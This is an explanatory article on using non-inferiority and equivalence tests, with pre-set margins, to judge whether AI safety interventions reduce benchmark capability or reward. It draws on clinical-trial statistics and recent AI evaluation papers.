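# Non-inferiority testing for the capability and reward costs of AI safety measures

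## Why is "no significant cost" weaker than "no cost"?

Non-inferiority testing is a statistical method for showing that a new version of something is not worse than the old version by more than a stated amount. It comes from clinical trials, where a cheaper or gentler drug can be worth having if it works nearly as well as the standard one. Similarly, a safety intervention is a change meant to make an AI system safer, such as extra training, a filter, a prompt or a constraint on actions, but it can also make the system worse at its job. To measure this, researchers compare the changed system with the reference system, which is the same system without the intervention, on either a capability metric (usually the share of benchmark tasks solved) or a reward metric (the score that reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise, or a similar score for an agent's episode).

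Write-ups very often report that a comparison found no significant loss, and readers conclude that the intervention causes no loss. A typical example is *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), which compares three language models before and after two kinds of preference training, in which a model learns to favour some answers over others. Mistral's score fell from 62.0% to between 61.6% and 61.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 66.0% to between 65.2% and 65.6% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The paper concludes that the training "did not significantly affect the models' capabilities". Losses under one point may well be harmless, but the paragraph that draws this conclusion gives no p-value or interval for any of the differences, so a reader cannot tell from it how large a loss the comparison could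 have missed.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) compares its method here with rival training methods rather than with the untrained model. Wherever a rival scored higher, the gap fell within a 95% interval, and the paper counts those cases as matches. Whether they are matches depends on how wide the intervals were.

### What a significance test measures

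Even if an intervention has no effect on capability, benchmark scores with and without it will usually differ a little, because a benchmark holds only a sample of the tasks people care about and because language models often answer with some randomness. A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the true difference is zero. The p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

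Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value also depends on every other assumption in the analysis, including that nobody chose which results to present after seeing them. A large p-value therefore means only that the data are not unusual if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions hold, and the same data may be no more unusual under many other hypotheses. Krishnamachari (2026) tells engineering students in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* that a large p-value is "only an absence of evidence against" the null hypothesis.

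Zero is just one value that a researcher can test. The same calculation works for a loss of 5 points or a gain of 3, and the values that survive at the 5% level make up the 95% confidence interval. If researchers built such intervals again and again from sound data, about 95% of them would contain the true difference. (This is a fact about the procedure over the long run. It does not give any single interval a 95% chance of being right.)

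A test can make two kinds of error. A Type I error, or false alarm, is finding a difference where none exists, and a Type II error, or miss, is failing to detect a real one. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size. The size has to be stated because large differences are easier to detect than small ones. Campbell (2012), in the James Lind Library's *Recognition of the need for adequate numbers of observations in clinical trials*, traces these ideas to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson in 1928, and gives the usual standards for a reliable trial as a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and power of at least 80%. The 0.05 significance threshold addresses only the first standard. It caps the false-alarm rate however small the study is, but the miss rate depends on the study's size and can be close to 95%, which the p-value does not show.

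From here on, Δ is the score with the intervention minus the score of the reference system, so a negative Δ is a loss. Tests are one-sided at 5% unless a study used a different test, meaning they check for a difference in only one direction and allow a 5% error rate in that direction. The example below is two-sided, as ordinary significance tests are.

### Fifty tasks

In an invented example, a developer has a benchmark of 50 tasks. The reference system solves 43 of them (86%). After the safety intervention, the system solves 41 (82%), a difference of −4 percentage points.

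If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would bounce around from one sample to the next, is

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 50 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 50) ≈ 0.073,

or 7.3 points. The observed 4 points come to only 0.55 standard errors, and a difference that far from zero in either direction turns up by chance about 59% of the time, so p ≈ 0.59. The 95% interval is −4 ± 1.96 × 7.3, which runs from about −18 to +10 points. (Both systems attempted the same tasks, and an analysis that pairs the results task by task can often do better. That comes later.)

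The developer can truthfully write "no significant difference", but this result does not establish that the intervention preserves capability. The table shows how well the same data fit other values of the true difference.

| True Δ under test | p-value | Compatible at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| −20 points | 0.03 | no |
| −15 points | 0.13 | yes |
| −8 points | 0.59 | yes |
| −4 points | 1.00 | yes |
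| 0 | 0.59 | yes |
| +5 points | 0.22 | yes |

A loss of 8 points fits these data as well as no loss at all, because the observed loss of 4 points lies halfway between them. From a starting point of 86%, a loss of 8 points would raise the failure rate from 14% to 22%, an increase of more than half. A gain of 5 points also fits. The observed loss of 4 points fits best, which is why Greenland and colleagues object even to the softer wording that a study "found no effect" when there was an observed effect that could not be distinguished from zero.

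With a reference score of 43 out of 50 tasks, the score after the intervention could have dropped to 35 and the usual test would still not have found a significant loss (p ≈ 0.053). The developer would have had to report a significant loss only if the score had dropped to 34, a loss of 18 percentage points.

A comparison of this size has low statistical power. If the intervention truly lowered the score by 10 points, the comparison would find a significant difference about one time in four. For a true loss of 5 points, it would find one about one time in ten. To reach 80% power with the same independent-samples analysis, the developer would need roughly 240 tasks per system for the 10-point loss and roughly 860 for the 5-point loss. If the scores had been the same 86% and 82% but on 5,000 tasks, the interval would have run from about −5.4 to −2.6 points, and the loss would have been statistically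 significant.

### Who gains from a weak test

The significance test suits a researcher who hopes to find an effect. Someone who claims that a new method raises scores has good reason to collect more data and reduce noise, since a sloppy experiment will probably not produce a significant result. The 5% threshold then limits the risk that they mistake noise for an improvement.

When developers hope to find "no cost", the incentives reverse. Suppose the developer had used only 10 tasks, and the system fell from 9 solved to 5. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for samples this small, gives p ≈ 0.14, so the developer can still report "no significant difference" even though the system lost nearly half its successes. A single run or an erratic grader also makes this result more likely than careful work would. Even a team acting in good faith will tend to get the reassuring answer if it is busy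 and runs only a quick capability check at the end of a safety project, because quick checks are small.

Selective reporting further weakens a claim of "no significant cost." Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value can be large because someone picked it for being large, just as people can pick small ones. People who worry about cherry-picking mostly watch for small p-values.

*Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of language models that train on their own outputs, shows how little a small probe can establish. Its probe measures how often a model refuses 50 mildly improper requests, each given four times. At 80% power, the smallest change the probe can detect is about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the change at issue was about 0.10. For one training method, three runs of the probe on the same stored models gave changes in the refusal rate of −0.015, −0.115 and −0.005, and only the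 second was significant. A team that ran the probe once could therefore have reported either a significant change or no significant change. Because the significant result failed to replicate, it also shows that a noisy test can suggest a change that isn't there as well as miss a real one.

A non-inferiority test shifts the burden of proof to the researcher who claims that the loss is acceptable. The researcher fixes a margin δ, the largest acceptable loss, before seeing the data, and may claim success only if the data rule out a loss that large. Noisy data therefore make the claim harder to support.

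### The same mistake in medicine

Doctors faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In 1854 Thomas Graham Balfour gave belladonna to 76 children to see whether it prevented scarlet fever. Two of them caught the disease, as did two of 75 untreated children. As Campbell recounts, Balfour said that the numbers were too small to justify any deduction, so he did not conclude that belladonna was useless.

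Later researchers were often less careful. *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size* (Freiman, Chalmers, Smith and colleagues, 1978) re-examined 71 randomised trials that their investigators had labelled "negative", and calculated what each could have detected. In 67 of them, the risk of missing a true 25% improvement was greater than 10%, and in 50 the risk of missing a true 50% improvement was also greater than 10%. The 90% confidence intervals around the observed results included a 25% improvement in 57 trials and a 50% improvement in 34. The survey concluded that many of the treatments doctors had dismissed as no different from the control had never been fairly tested.

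The survey became famous, but practice did not change much. Moher, Dulberg and Wells (1994), in *Statistical Power, Sample Size, and Their Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials*, checked the trials that three leading journals published in 1975, 1980, 1985 and 1990. Of the 70 negative trials whose power they could calculate, 16% had 80% power to detect a 25% relative difference, and 36% had 80% power to detect a 50% difference. These shares did not improve consistently over the years. The share of negative trials that reported a sample-size calculation did rise, from none in 1975 to 43% in 1990.

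In a one-page BMJ note, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling trials "negative", because the word suggests that a trial has shown no difference when usually it has only failed to show one. Their example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, octreotide (a drug) and sclerotherapy (an injection that closes the vein). The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but enrolled 100. This gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real, which is about the chance of a false positive when there is no difference. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

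Altman and Bland also give an example of the harm such readings can do. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had statistically significant results, but the pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Because most of the individual results were not significant, doctors were slow to recognize the value of streptokinase, the main drug in those trials.

Researchers in other fields also mistake a statistically insignificant result for evidence of no effect. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald finds that over 72% of abstracts in top economics journals that report an insignificant result claim there is no meaningful relationship at all. In its announcement of an August 2026 paper on the problem in the journal PNAS, the University of Oxford estimates that about half of research papers and conference presentations make this error.

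### When a null result is evidence

Failing to find something can be strong evidence that it isn't there, if the search would have found it. If someone searches a small, well-lit room for an elephant and finds none, that is excellent evidence that there is no elephant in the room.

Moher and colleagues say that a negative trial is interpretable when its sample was large enough to detect a clinically important effect, and it then shows that the treatment had no effect that large. Martin Burton, writing for Cochrane UK, part of a network that reviews medical evidence, says that when large numbers of patients show no detectable difference, it is fair to conclude that a treatment "does not work", because any remaining effect is trivially small. For a benchmark, suppose the reference system solves 4,300 of 5,000 tasks and the system with the intervention solves 4,295. The 95% interval for the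 change in solve rate is about −1.5 to +1.3 percentage points. Like the result from 50 tasks, this one is not significant, but it makes a loss of 5 points on tasks like these very hard to believe.

We can roughly measure the strength of a null result by comparing how often it would occur with no loss and with a serious loss. In the 50-task example, a non-significant result occurs about 95% of the time when there is no loss and about 75% of the time when the true loss is 10 points, so it favours "no loss" by a factor of less than 1.3. Someone who started at even odds between the two would end at about 56 to 44, a shift that barely justifies running the benchmark. With 80% power to detect a 10-point loss, the factor would be nearly 5, and even odds would become about 83 to 17.

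Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests for harmful output, and argues against critics who treat safety benchmarks as close to worthless. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only about 1.3. The same result is weaker evidence in the second comparison because the difference between the two rates is smaller.

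Sample size is only part of the problem. Kaur also considers a testing procedure that elicits harm from safe and unsafe models equally often. When it fails to elicit harm, the result gives no information about whether the model is safe, however often the tester repeats the test. Capability tests can have the same defect. Five thousand tasks so easy that both systems solve nearly all of them would give a very narrow interval around zero, but they wouldn't show how much the intervention reduces performance on harder tasks.

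## How does a non-inferiority test work?

A non-inferiority test uses the same scores and the same standard error as a significance test, but starts from a different null hypothesis. The researcher assumes that the intervention costs too much, and then checks whether the data contradict that assumption. With Δ for the true difference and δ for the margin, the hypotheses are

- null: Δ ≤ −δ (the loss is δ or more)
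- alternative: Δ > −δ (the loss is smaller than δ, or there is no loss).

If δ is 3 percentage points, the null hypothesis is that the true loss is 3 points or more. A researcher who rejects it can claim non-inferiority, but failing to reject it does not show that the null hypothesis is true.

The statistician William Blackwelder argued for this reversal in clinical trials in a 1982 paper, *"Proving the Null Hypothesis" in Clinical Trials*. His reason was that no trial can show two treatments to be exactly equal, so the hypothesis worth rejecting is that the standard treatment is better by at least some stated amount. Benchmarks have the same limitation. No realistic number of tasks can separate a loss of zero from a loss of a hundredth of a point, so "no cost" can only mean "no cost as large as δ", and a reader who doesn't know δ doesn't know what the developer has claimed. (Choosing δ is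 a judgement about which losses matter, and the next section covers it.)

### The statistic and the interval rule

The test statistic is

T = (Δ̂ + δ) / SE,

where Δ̂ is the observed difference and SE is its standard error. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, use this form to compare methods of training a model. An ordinary significance test divides Δ̂ alone by the standard error, which measures how far the result lies from zero. Adding δ measures how far it lies from the edge of the unacceptable region instead.

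With plenty of data, T exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time if the true loss is exactly δ, so a researcher testing at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when T is above 1.645. With only a few training runs, the standard error is itself a rough estimate, so the cut-off has to be higher. Student's t distribution gives a cut-off of 1.81 with ten degrees of freedom (roughly, ten independent pieces of information about the noise) and 2.92 with two.

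A little algebra turns this into a rule about intervals. T is above 1.645 exactly when

Δ̂ − 1.645 × SE > −δ.

The left-hand side is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on Δ, and the researcher claims non-inferiority if it lies above −δ. It is also the lower end of a two-sided 90% interval, which leaves out 5% at each end. If a paper gives a two-sided 95% interval, readers can use its lower end in the same way, but the test is then stricter, with a significance level of 2.5%.

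Knopov and Shvai recommend publishing the interval next to the margin, partly because readers can then see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of δ. Someone who thinks a margin of 3 points is too generous can compare the bound with 2 points instead.

In the earlier 50-task example, the observed difference was −4 points and the standard error was 7.3, so the lower bound is about −16 and the result would fail at any margin below about 16 points. To pass at a margin of 3 points, the system with the intervention would have had to solve 47 of the 50 tasks, four more than the reference system. In the 5,000-task example, the reference system solved 4,300 tasks and the system with the intervention solved 4,295, so the lower bound is about −1.2 and the result passes at a margin of 3 points.

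### Three results at a margin of 3 points

All three results below are invented, and all figures except T and the p-value are in percentage points.

| Observed difference | Standard error | T | Lower bound | Non-inferior at δ = 3? | p-value for zero difference (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.8 | 2.50 | −2.3 | shown | 0.21 |
| −1.0 | 1.6 | 1.25 | −3.6 | not shown | 0.53 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 3.00 | −2.3 | shown | 0.003 |

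Two of the results have the same observed loss of 1 point. The data rule out a loss of 3 points when the standard error is 0.8, but not when it is 1.6. The p-value for zero difference rises from 0.21 to 0.53 as the standard error doubles, so a reader who treats a large p-value as reassurance would prefer the noisier experiment.

The result with an observed loss of 1.5 points passes the non-inferiority test, although the loss is significantly different from zero. These findings are compatible because the two tests compare Δ with different values. The 90% interval runs from −2.3 to −0.7, which excludes both a loss of 3 points and no loss. The intervention very probably makes the system worse, but by an amount that the developer had agreed in advance to accept.

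An intervention can therefore be non-inferior and still reduce performance. An accurate summary of this result would be that the intervention lowers the score by about 1.5 points and that the data rule out a loss of 3. A developer who summarised it as "no loss" would be misreporting it. Large benchmarks will regularly produce results like this, because with enough tasks even a small true loss becomes statistically significant while staying well inside the margin.

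### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

The same interval can support three different claims.

| Claim | Null hypothesis to reject | Where the interval must lie |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | Δ ≤ 0 | lower bound above 0 |
| Non-inferiority | Δ ≤ −δ | lower bound above −δ |
| Equivalence | Δ ≤ −δ or Δ ≥ δ | both bounds between −δ and δ |

The standard test for equivalence comes from drug regulation. To sell a generic drug, a manufacturer has to show that about as much of the drug reaches the patient's blood as with the original. Too little may not work and too much may be dangerous, so differences in either direction count against the generic. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), by Donald Schuirmann of the US Food and Drug Administration, analyses the method now known as TOST, for "two one-sided tests". The researcher tests the hypotheses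 Δ ≤ −δ and Δ ≥ δ separately, each at the 5% level, and claims equivalence only after rejecting both. The test of Δ ≤ −δ is the non-inferiority test. Knopov and Shvai point experimental scientists to a 2017 primer by the psychologist Daniël Lakens.

The overall chance of falsely claiming equivalence stays at or below 5%, even though running two tests usually gives a researcher two chances of a false positive. This is because the researcher must reject both Δ ≤ −δ and Δ ≥ δ to claim equivalence. If the true difference is exactly −δ, the researcher wrongly rejects Δ ≤ −δ at most 5% of the time, and having to reject Δ ≥ δ too can only lower the chance of a false claim. The same holds if the true difference is exactly δ, and Δ can't equal both values at once.

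TOST at 5% goes with a 90% interval, not a 95% one, because a 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, matching the level of each one-sided test. Rejecting Δ ≤ −δ at 5% means the lower end of the 90% interval lies above −δ, and rejecting Δ ≥ δ at 5% means the upper end lies below δ. Both tests reject exactly when the whole interval fits between −δ and δ. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% at each end, so requiring it to fit would amount to two tests at 2.5%.

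The p-value for TOST is the larger of the two one-sided p-values, so both must be small to establish equivalence. Schuirmann compares this with a procedure by Hauck and Anderson, which uses the difference between the two p-values. If a study is so noisy that the one-sided p-values are 0.44 and 0.40, TOST gives 0.44, but Hauck and Anderson's procedure gives 0.04, which is small enough to declare equivalence. Schuirmann concedes that their procedure has more power and offers real advantages in moderately imprecise studies, but he objects that an inadequate study should have no chance of passing.

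An observed difference inside the margin isn't enough either. Knopov and Shvai began their work after an experiment in which two training methods differed by less than 0.006 in AUROC, a 0-to-1 measure of how well a detector separates two kinds of input. The margin was 0.01, but with only two training runs per method, TOST gave p = 0.33.

A claim that a safety intervention has "no cost" calls for a non-inferiority test, because the concern is that the system has got worse. Nobody would reject a safety filter because it also raised the benchmark score. An equivalence test would require the developer to rule out a gain of δ as well as a loss, so an intervention that improved the system could fail. Equivalence is the right standard when someone claims that two systems are interchangeable, or when a higher score could itself be a problem. A superiority test would require the developer to show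 that the intervention improved the system, which is more than the developer has claimed.

### A margin fixed before the runs

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) use this procedure in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, which studies language models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when someone argues against it. They train a model to argue against its own answers and judge whether the objections hold. Then they test whether its accuracy after a challenge stays close to its accuracy before one.

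Before running any further challengers, and before knowing which models would pass, they chose GPT-5-mini as the main challenger, set the margin at 0.05 (5 percentage points of accuracy), and committed to reporting the result either way. For the trained model, the interval for the change in accuracy under challenge was [−0.015, +0.061]. Its lower end is above −0.05, so the model passes. The original model fails, with an interval of [−0.288, −0.135].

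The upper end of the trained model's interval is above +0.05, so the same data would not establish equivalence. That doesn't matter here, because a model that does better after a challenge is no cause for concern. The original model's whole interval lies below −0.05, so the data show a loss larger than the margin, and probably at least 13.5 points. This failure is much more informative than the one in the table above, where the bound was −3.6 but the interval still included zero.

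The paragraph that reports the test doesn't give the confidence level of the intervals, so a reader can't tell the error rate. The verdict holds anyway, because even if the passing interval is only a 90% one, widening it to 99% would put the lower end near −0.037, still inside the margin. The test compares each model's accuracy under challenge with its own accuracy without a challenge, not a safety intervention with a reference system, but the arithmetic would be the same for a safety intervention.

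### What a pass guarantees

A developer who follows the procedure will wrongly claim non-inferiority 5% of the time if the true loss is exactly δ, and less often if it is larger. For example, with a margin of 3 points and a standard error of 0.8, a safety measure with a true loss of 4 points would pass about once in 500 tries.

The limit holds only if the assumptions behind the calculation do. The observed difference must roughly follow a normal distribution (or whichever distribution the test uses), and the standard error must include all the noise that matters for the claim, such as variation between training runs as well as between tasks. The developer must also have fixed the margin and the analysis in advance. A developer who sees a lower bound of −3.6 and then decides that a 4-point loss is acceptable could pass any result the same way, so no error rate applies to the procedure.

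Even when all the assumptions hold, a pass doesn't prove that the true loss is below δ, or mean that there is a 95% probability that it is. That probability depends on how common large losses are among the interventions tested. Suppose developers test 100 interventions, of which half cause a loss of exactly 3 points and half cause no loss, and the tests pass 5% of the first group and 80% of the second. On average, 2.5 interventions with a loss and 40 without one will pass, so about 6% of the passes are wrong. If 90 of the 100 had caused the loss, 4.5 interventions with a loss and 8 without one would pass, and more than a third of the passes would be wrong. Bayesian methods, which a later section covers, build assumptions about how common such losses are into the analysis.

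### Why high power is not a substitute

Some researchers try to strengthen a non-significant result with a power calculation, but this method allows too many errors. For example, a developer might write, "We designed the evaluation to have 80% power to detect a 3-point loss, and we found no significant difference, so the loss is smaller than 3 points." This is still much better than ignoring power, and for years it was a standard method in drug regulation.

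An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect a 3-point loss if the standard error is about 1.07 points. If the true loss is 3 points, the result will be non-significant 20% of the time, and each time the developer will wrongly announce that the loss is smaller than 3 points. That is four times the error rate of a non-inferiority test. The developer could even observe a loss of 2.1 points, just short of significance, and make the same announcement even though the lower confidence bound on the change in score is −3.9 points.

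Schuirmann examined a version of this method that he called the power approach. The true amount of noise isn't known in advance, so the researcher estimates it from the finished study. The researcher then declares equivalence if the difference is not statistically significant and the estimated power to detect a difference at the limit is at least 80%. In Schuirmann's example, the limits are ±20 units and the study has ten degrees of freedom. An observed difference of 10 units passes with a standard error of 6 but fails with a standard error of 2, because the greater precision makes the difference statistically significant.

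This gets the role of precision backwards. If the observed difference is 10 units, a smaller standard error makes it more certain that the true difference is under 20. TOST therefore gives the opposite result for both studies. The noisy study fails because its 90% interval, from about −1 to 21, extends past 20, while the precise study passes with an interval from about 6 to 14.

Schuirmann also calculated how often the power approach declares equivalence when the true difference lies exactly at the limit. This happens at most about 6% of the time with ten degrees of freedom and 12% with 100, and the maximum approaches 20% as studies grow. In very precise studies, however, the power approach is too strict. When the standard error is one-eighth of the limit, it almost never passes a true difference of 60% of the limit, while TOST passes it more than 90% of the time. In a middle range of precision,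 the power approach is more likely than TOST to recognise treatments that really are equivalent, but only because it has a higher risk of false passes. If TOST is allowed the same risk, it does at least as well everywhere.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, object to the reasoning as well as the error rates. The argument from planned power goes back at least to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who held that when a high-powered study finds no significant effect, researchers can accept that the effect is smaller than the one the study was designed to detect. Hoenig and Heisey reply that this assumes the study achieved its intended power and ignores what the study found. In one of their examples, the observed mean is 2 and the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the result is not significant. The test had about 97% power to detect a true value of 4. By Cohen's reasoning, a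 value of 4 is therefore very unlikely, yet it lies inside the confidence interval.

Some researchers calculate power from the effect they observed instead of from a margin. This "observed power" is even less useful, because it is just the p-value in another form. For a one-sided test, Hoenig and Heisey give it as

observed power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − z),

where z is the observed effect divided by its standard error and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The p-value is 1 − Φ(z), so either number determines the other. A result with p exactly 0.05 always has an observed power of 50%, and a less significant result has less. Nobody can use this calculation to show that a non-significant result came from a powerful test, because in a test like this the observed power of a non-significant result is always low.

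Treating high observed power as evidence of "no difference" also leads to absurd comparisons. Suppose two evaluations each have a standard error of 0.8 points, and the first finds a loss of 1.5 points while the second finds a loss of 0.2. Neither loss is significant in a two-sided test. Observed power is about 47% for the first and about 6% for the second, so the evaluation that found the larger loss would count as stronger evidence of no loss.

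Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016), a blog post that criticises how people use Hoenig and Heisey's article and defends some power calculations with observed effects, agrees that these calculations are often uninformative for a single test. A later post, Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), adds that the objection doesn't cover every power analysis done after the data are in. That seems right. The 1978 survey of "negative" trials calculated what each trial could have detected, and this was a fair way to criticise how doctors designed trials. But the confidence interval is a better guide to whether one finished evaluation rules out a loss of δ.

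Power is still essential for planning, provided the developer calculates it for the non-inferiority test itself. With a margin of 3 points and a true loss of 1 point, an evaluation with a standard error of 0.8 has about an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. If the standard error is 1.6, the chance is about 35%, so the developer would probably fail to show it even though the true loss is within the margin.

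## How large a loss may be called acceptable?

The non-inferiority test checks whether a loss is smaller than δ, but the statistics don't determine what δ should be. Any safety intervention passes if the margin is wide enough. At a margin of 20 points, even the earlier 50-task comparison passes, because its lower bound was about −16 points. Whoever picks the margin decides which losses users must accept, so readers need to know the reasons for the choice.

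A loss in percentage points is easier to judge when converted into practical consequences. If a coding agent attempts 10,000 tasks a day, a drop of 3 percentage points in its success rate means 300 more failures a day. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to fix each one, that adds 100 hours of work a day. This loss may be acceptable for an intervention that stops the agent from deleting users' files, but not for one that makes it slightly more polite.

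### M1 and M2

Drug regulators have the most developed method for choosing a margin. The US Food and Drug Administration sets it out in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). The method typically applies when a company wants to compare a new drug with an established one, but can't ethically give anyone a placebo because the established drug is known to work.

The company first uses older placebo-controlled trials to estimate M1, the whole effect that the established drug can be expected to have in the new trial. If the new drug is worse than the established one by M1 or more, it may be no better than a placebo, so no margin wider than M1 makes sense. The company then uses clinical judgement to choose M2, the largest part of that effect that patients could reasonably give up, which is usually much smaller than M1.

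One of the FDA's worked examples concerns warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. In the pooled placebo-controlled trials, warfarin cut the risk by about 64%, but the FDA uses the cautious end of the 95% interval, a cut of 47%. At that figure, patients without warfarin have about 1.9 times the risk of patients who take it, so M1 is a risk ratio of 1.9. Keeping half of the effect gives an M2 of about 1.38, the square root of 1.9, because halving an effect on a ratio scale means taking a square root. A trial of a new drug would therefore have to rule out a risk 38% higher than warfarin's.

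This method assumes that the past effect still holds, which trialists call the constancy assumption. If today's patients are healthier or get better care, warfarin may prevent fewer strokes than it used to, and the old M1 would be too large. The new trial can't check this because it has no placebo group.

European regulators are more sceptical of fixed fractions. In its *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005), the European Medicines Agency says it is not appropriate to define the margin simply as a proportion of the established drug's advantage over placebo. Losing half the effect of an extremely effective drug would be a large loss. In 2024 the agency published a concept paper proposing a new guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence trials.

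### Half of a known effect

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, apply the clinical method to image generators. They train each generator partly on its own judgement of its pictures, which is cheap but unreliable, and partly on scores from outside models. They then ask whether outside scores for a small share of the pictures work as well as an outside judge that scores every picture. Their margin is

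δ = max{κE, c × SE},

where E is the advantage of full outside judging over none, SE is the standard error of the generator's score before this training, κ is ½ and c is 2. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their prompts, the first generator scored 56.0 with full outside judging and 44.9 with none. E is therefore 11.1 points and the margin is 5.55. On DPG-Bench, another test of matching pictures to prompts, the margin is 2.25 points.

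Chen and Pan don't need the constancy assumption, because they measured both training methods in the same experiment. AI researchers can often do this because, unlike in a clinical trial, rerunning a bad method doesn't harm patients. However, Chen and Pan use their best estimate of E, not a cautious one. Given their reported standard errors, a cautious lower limit for E would be roughly 8 points, which would lower the GenEval margin to about 4.

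The choice of comparison causes a bigger problem. Training without outside judging acted like a harmful placebo in a clinical trial, lowering the generator's GenEval score from 49.5 to 44.9. E therefore includes the damage that outside judging prevents as well as the improvement it brings, which widens the margin. As a result, a method could meet the standard for "as good as full judging" and still leave the generator worse than it was before training. On DPG-Bench, a method can pass with a true score just above 76.75, although the generator scored 76.9 before any of this training. For the second generator that Chen and Pan test, the bar is 84.0 and the score before training was 85.0.

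If we measure E from the generator's score before training instead, the margins for the first generator fall to 3.25 points on GenEval and 1.16 on DPG-Bench. Of the eight methods Chen and Pan tested on this generator, seven passed under their margins and four would pass under these smaller ones. Their full method still passes when outside models score one picture in 16 or one in 32, so their main claims hold. They also tried other values of κ and found that when outside models score one picture in 64, the method passes only if κ is at least about 0.4.

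A developer could set a margin for a safety intervention in the same way. Suppose a round of training raised a coding score from 40% to 52%. A filter that lowers the score by 12 points would cancel that gain, so M1 is 12 points. To keep three quarters of the gain, the developer would set M2 at 3 points. The European objection applies here too. If the training had raised the score from 10% to 52%, keeping half the gain would still allow a loss of 21 points, which few users would call acceptable.

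### Margins that come from noise

Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studies models that choose from a list of options and give a probability for each. Brom compares accuracy using a margin of 2 points, based on how finely the experiment can measure. With 2,000 test items and an accuracy near 95%, the 95% interval extends about one point to either side of the score, and Brom takes 2 points as the smallest margin that a paired comparison could show. Brom says this margin is not based on the consequences of errors, and advises users to choose a smaller one if the consequences of wrong actions are serious. At 95% accuracy, a loss of 2 points raises the error rate from 5% to 7%, a 40% increase in errors.

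Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Operon-S1*, calculate a separate margin for each benchmark. They add a fast decision model to a biomedical research agent, which makes recurring judgements such as which files are relevant and whether the agent should stop. They want to show that it doesn't lower the agent's scores, and set the margin at

δ = 2.8σ / √R,

where σ is the standard deviation of the original agent's score across repeated runs of the benchmark and R is the number of runs. The margin is therefore 2.8 times the standard error of the original agent's average score. (The factor 2.8 is also 1.96 + 0.84, the number of standard errors that a true difference must span for a two-sided test at the 5% level to have 80% power.)

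This rule tolerates a larger loss when the benchmark is noisier. To see how far this can go, take a simplified version in which the margin is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. A result passes when (Δ̂ + 2.8 SE) / SE is above 1.645, which is the same as

Δ̂ > −1.155 × SE.

The result no longer depends on the margin, only on whether the observed loss is large compared with the noise, as in an ordinary significance test. The cut-off is stricter than the −1.645 × SE used for "no significant loss", but it has the same defect. The table shows what happens to an intervention whose true loss is 3 points.

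| Standard error (points) | Margin (points) | Chance that a true 3-point loss passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | almost none |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3% |
| 2 | 5.6 | 37% |
| 4 | 11.2 | 66% |

With a fixed margin of 3 points, the chance would be 5% in every row. Under the noise-based rule, a developer can make the intervention more likely to pass by using fewer tasks or a less consistent grader. In the formula that Hou and colleagues use, cutting the baseline runs from four to two widens the margin by about 40% if σ stays the same. The European Medicines Agency rejects a similar argument in its 2005 guideline, because dividing a difference by its standard deviation shows how hard the difference is to detect, but not whether it matters.

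The noise is still worth checking when choosing a margin, because even a harmless intervention will almost always fail if the margin is far below what the experiment can resolve. In the 50-task example, the standard error was 7.3 points, so an intervention with no effect on performance would pass at a margin of 1 point only about 7% of the time.

But the formula in *Operon-S1* doesn't reliably prevent this either. On SeqQA, a benchmark of 600 questions about biological sequences, two runs of the original agent happened to agree very closely, so the margin was only 0.23 points, which is less than two questions. On BixBench-Verified-50, which has 50 data-analysis tasks, the margin was 2.8 points. Hou and colleagues also ran a control that never intervenes. It scored 3.0 points below the original agent, with a 95% interval for the difference from −9.2 to +2.3, so it failed to show non-inferiority.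 The margin reflects only how much scores vary between runs, while the interval also reflects which 50 tasks are in the benchmark. On a third benchmark, only one baseline run was available, so σ could not be estimated and there was no margin. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that limited precision affects the verdicts on SeqQA and BixBench.

Noise is a better guide to how many tasks to run than to how large a loss to accept. If a developer can accept a loss of 1 point but the benchmark can only rule out losses above 5 points, the developer needs more tasks or a better benchmark. Without either, the result is inconclusive, and widening the margin to 5 points would only hide this.

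### Points, successes and failures

A loss of the same number of points can be small or large, depending on the reference system's starting score. The table shows a 2-point loss from four starting scores.

| Reference score | Share of successes lost | Increase in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
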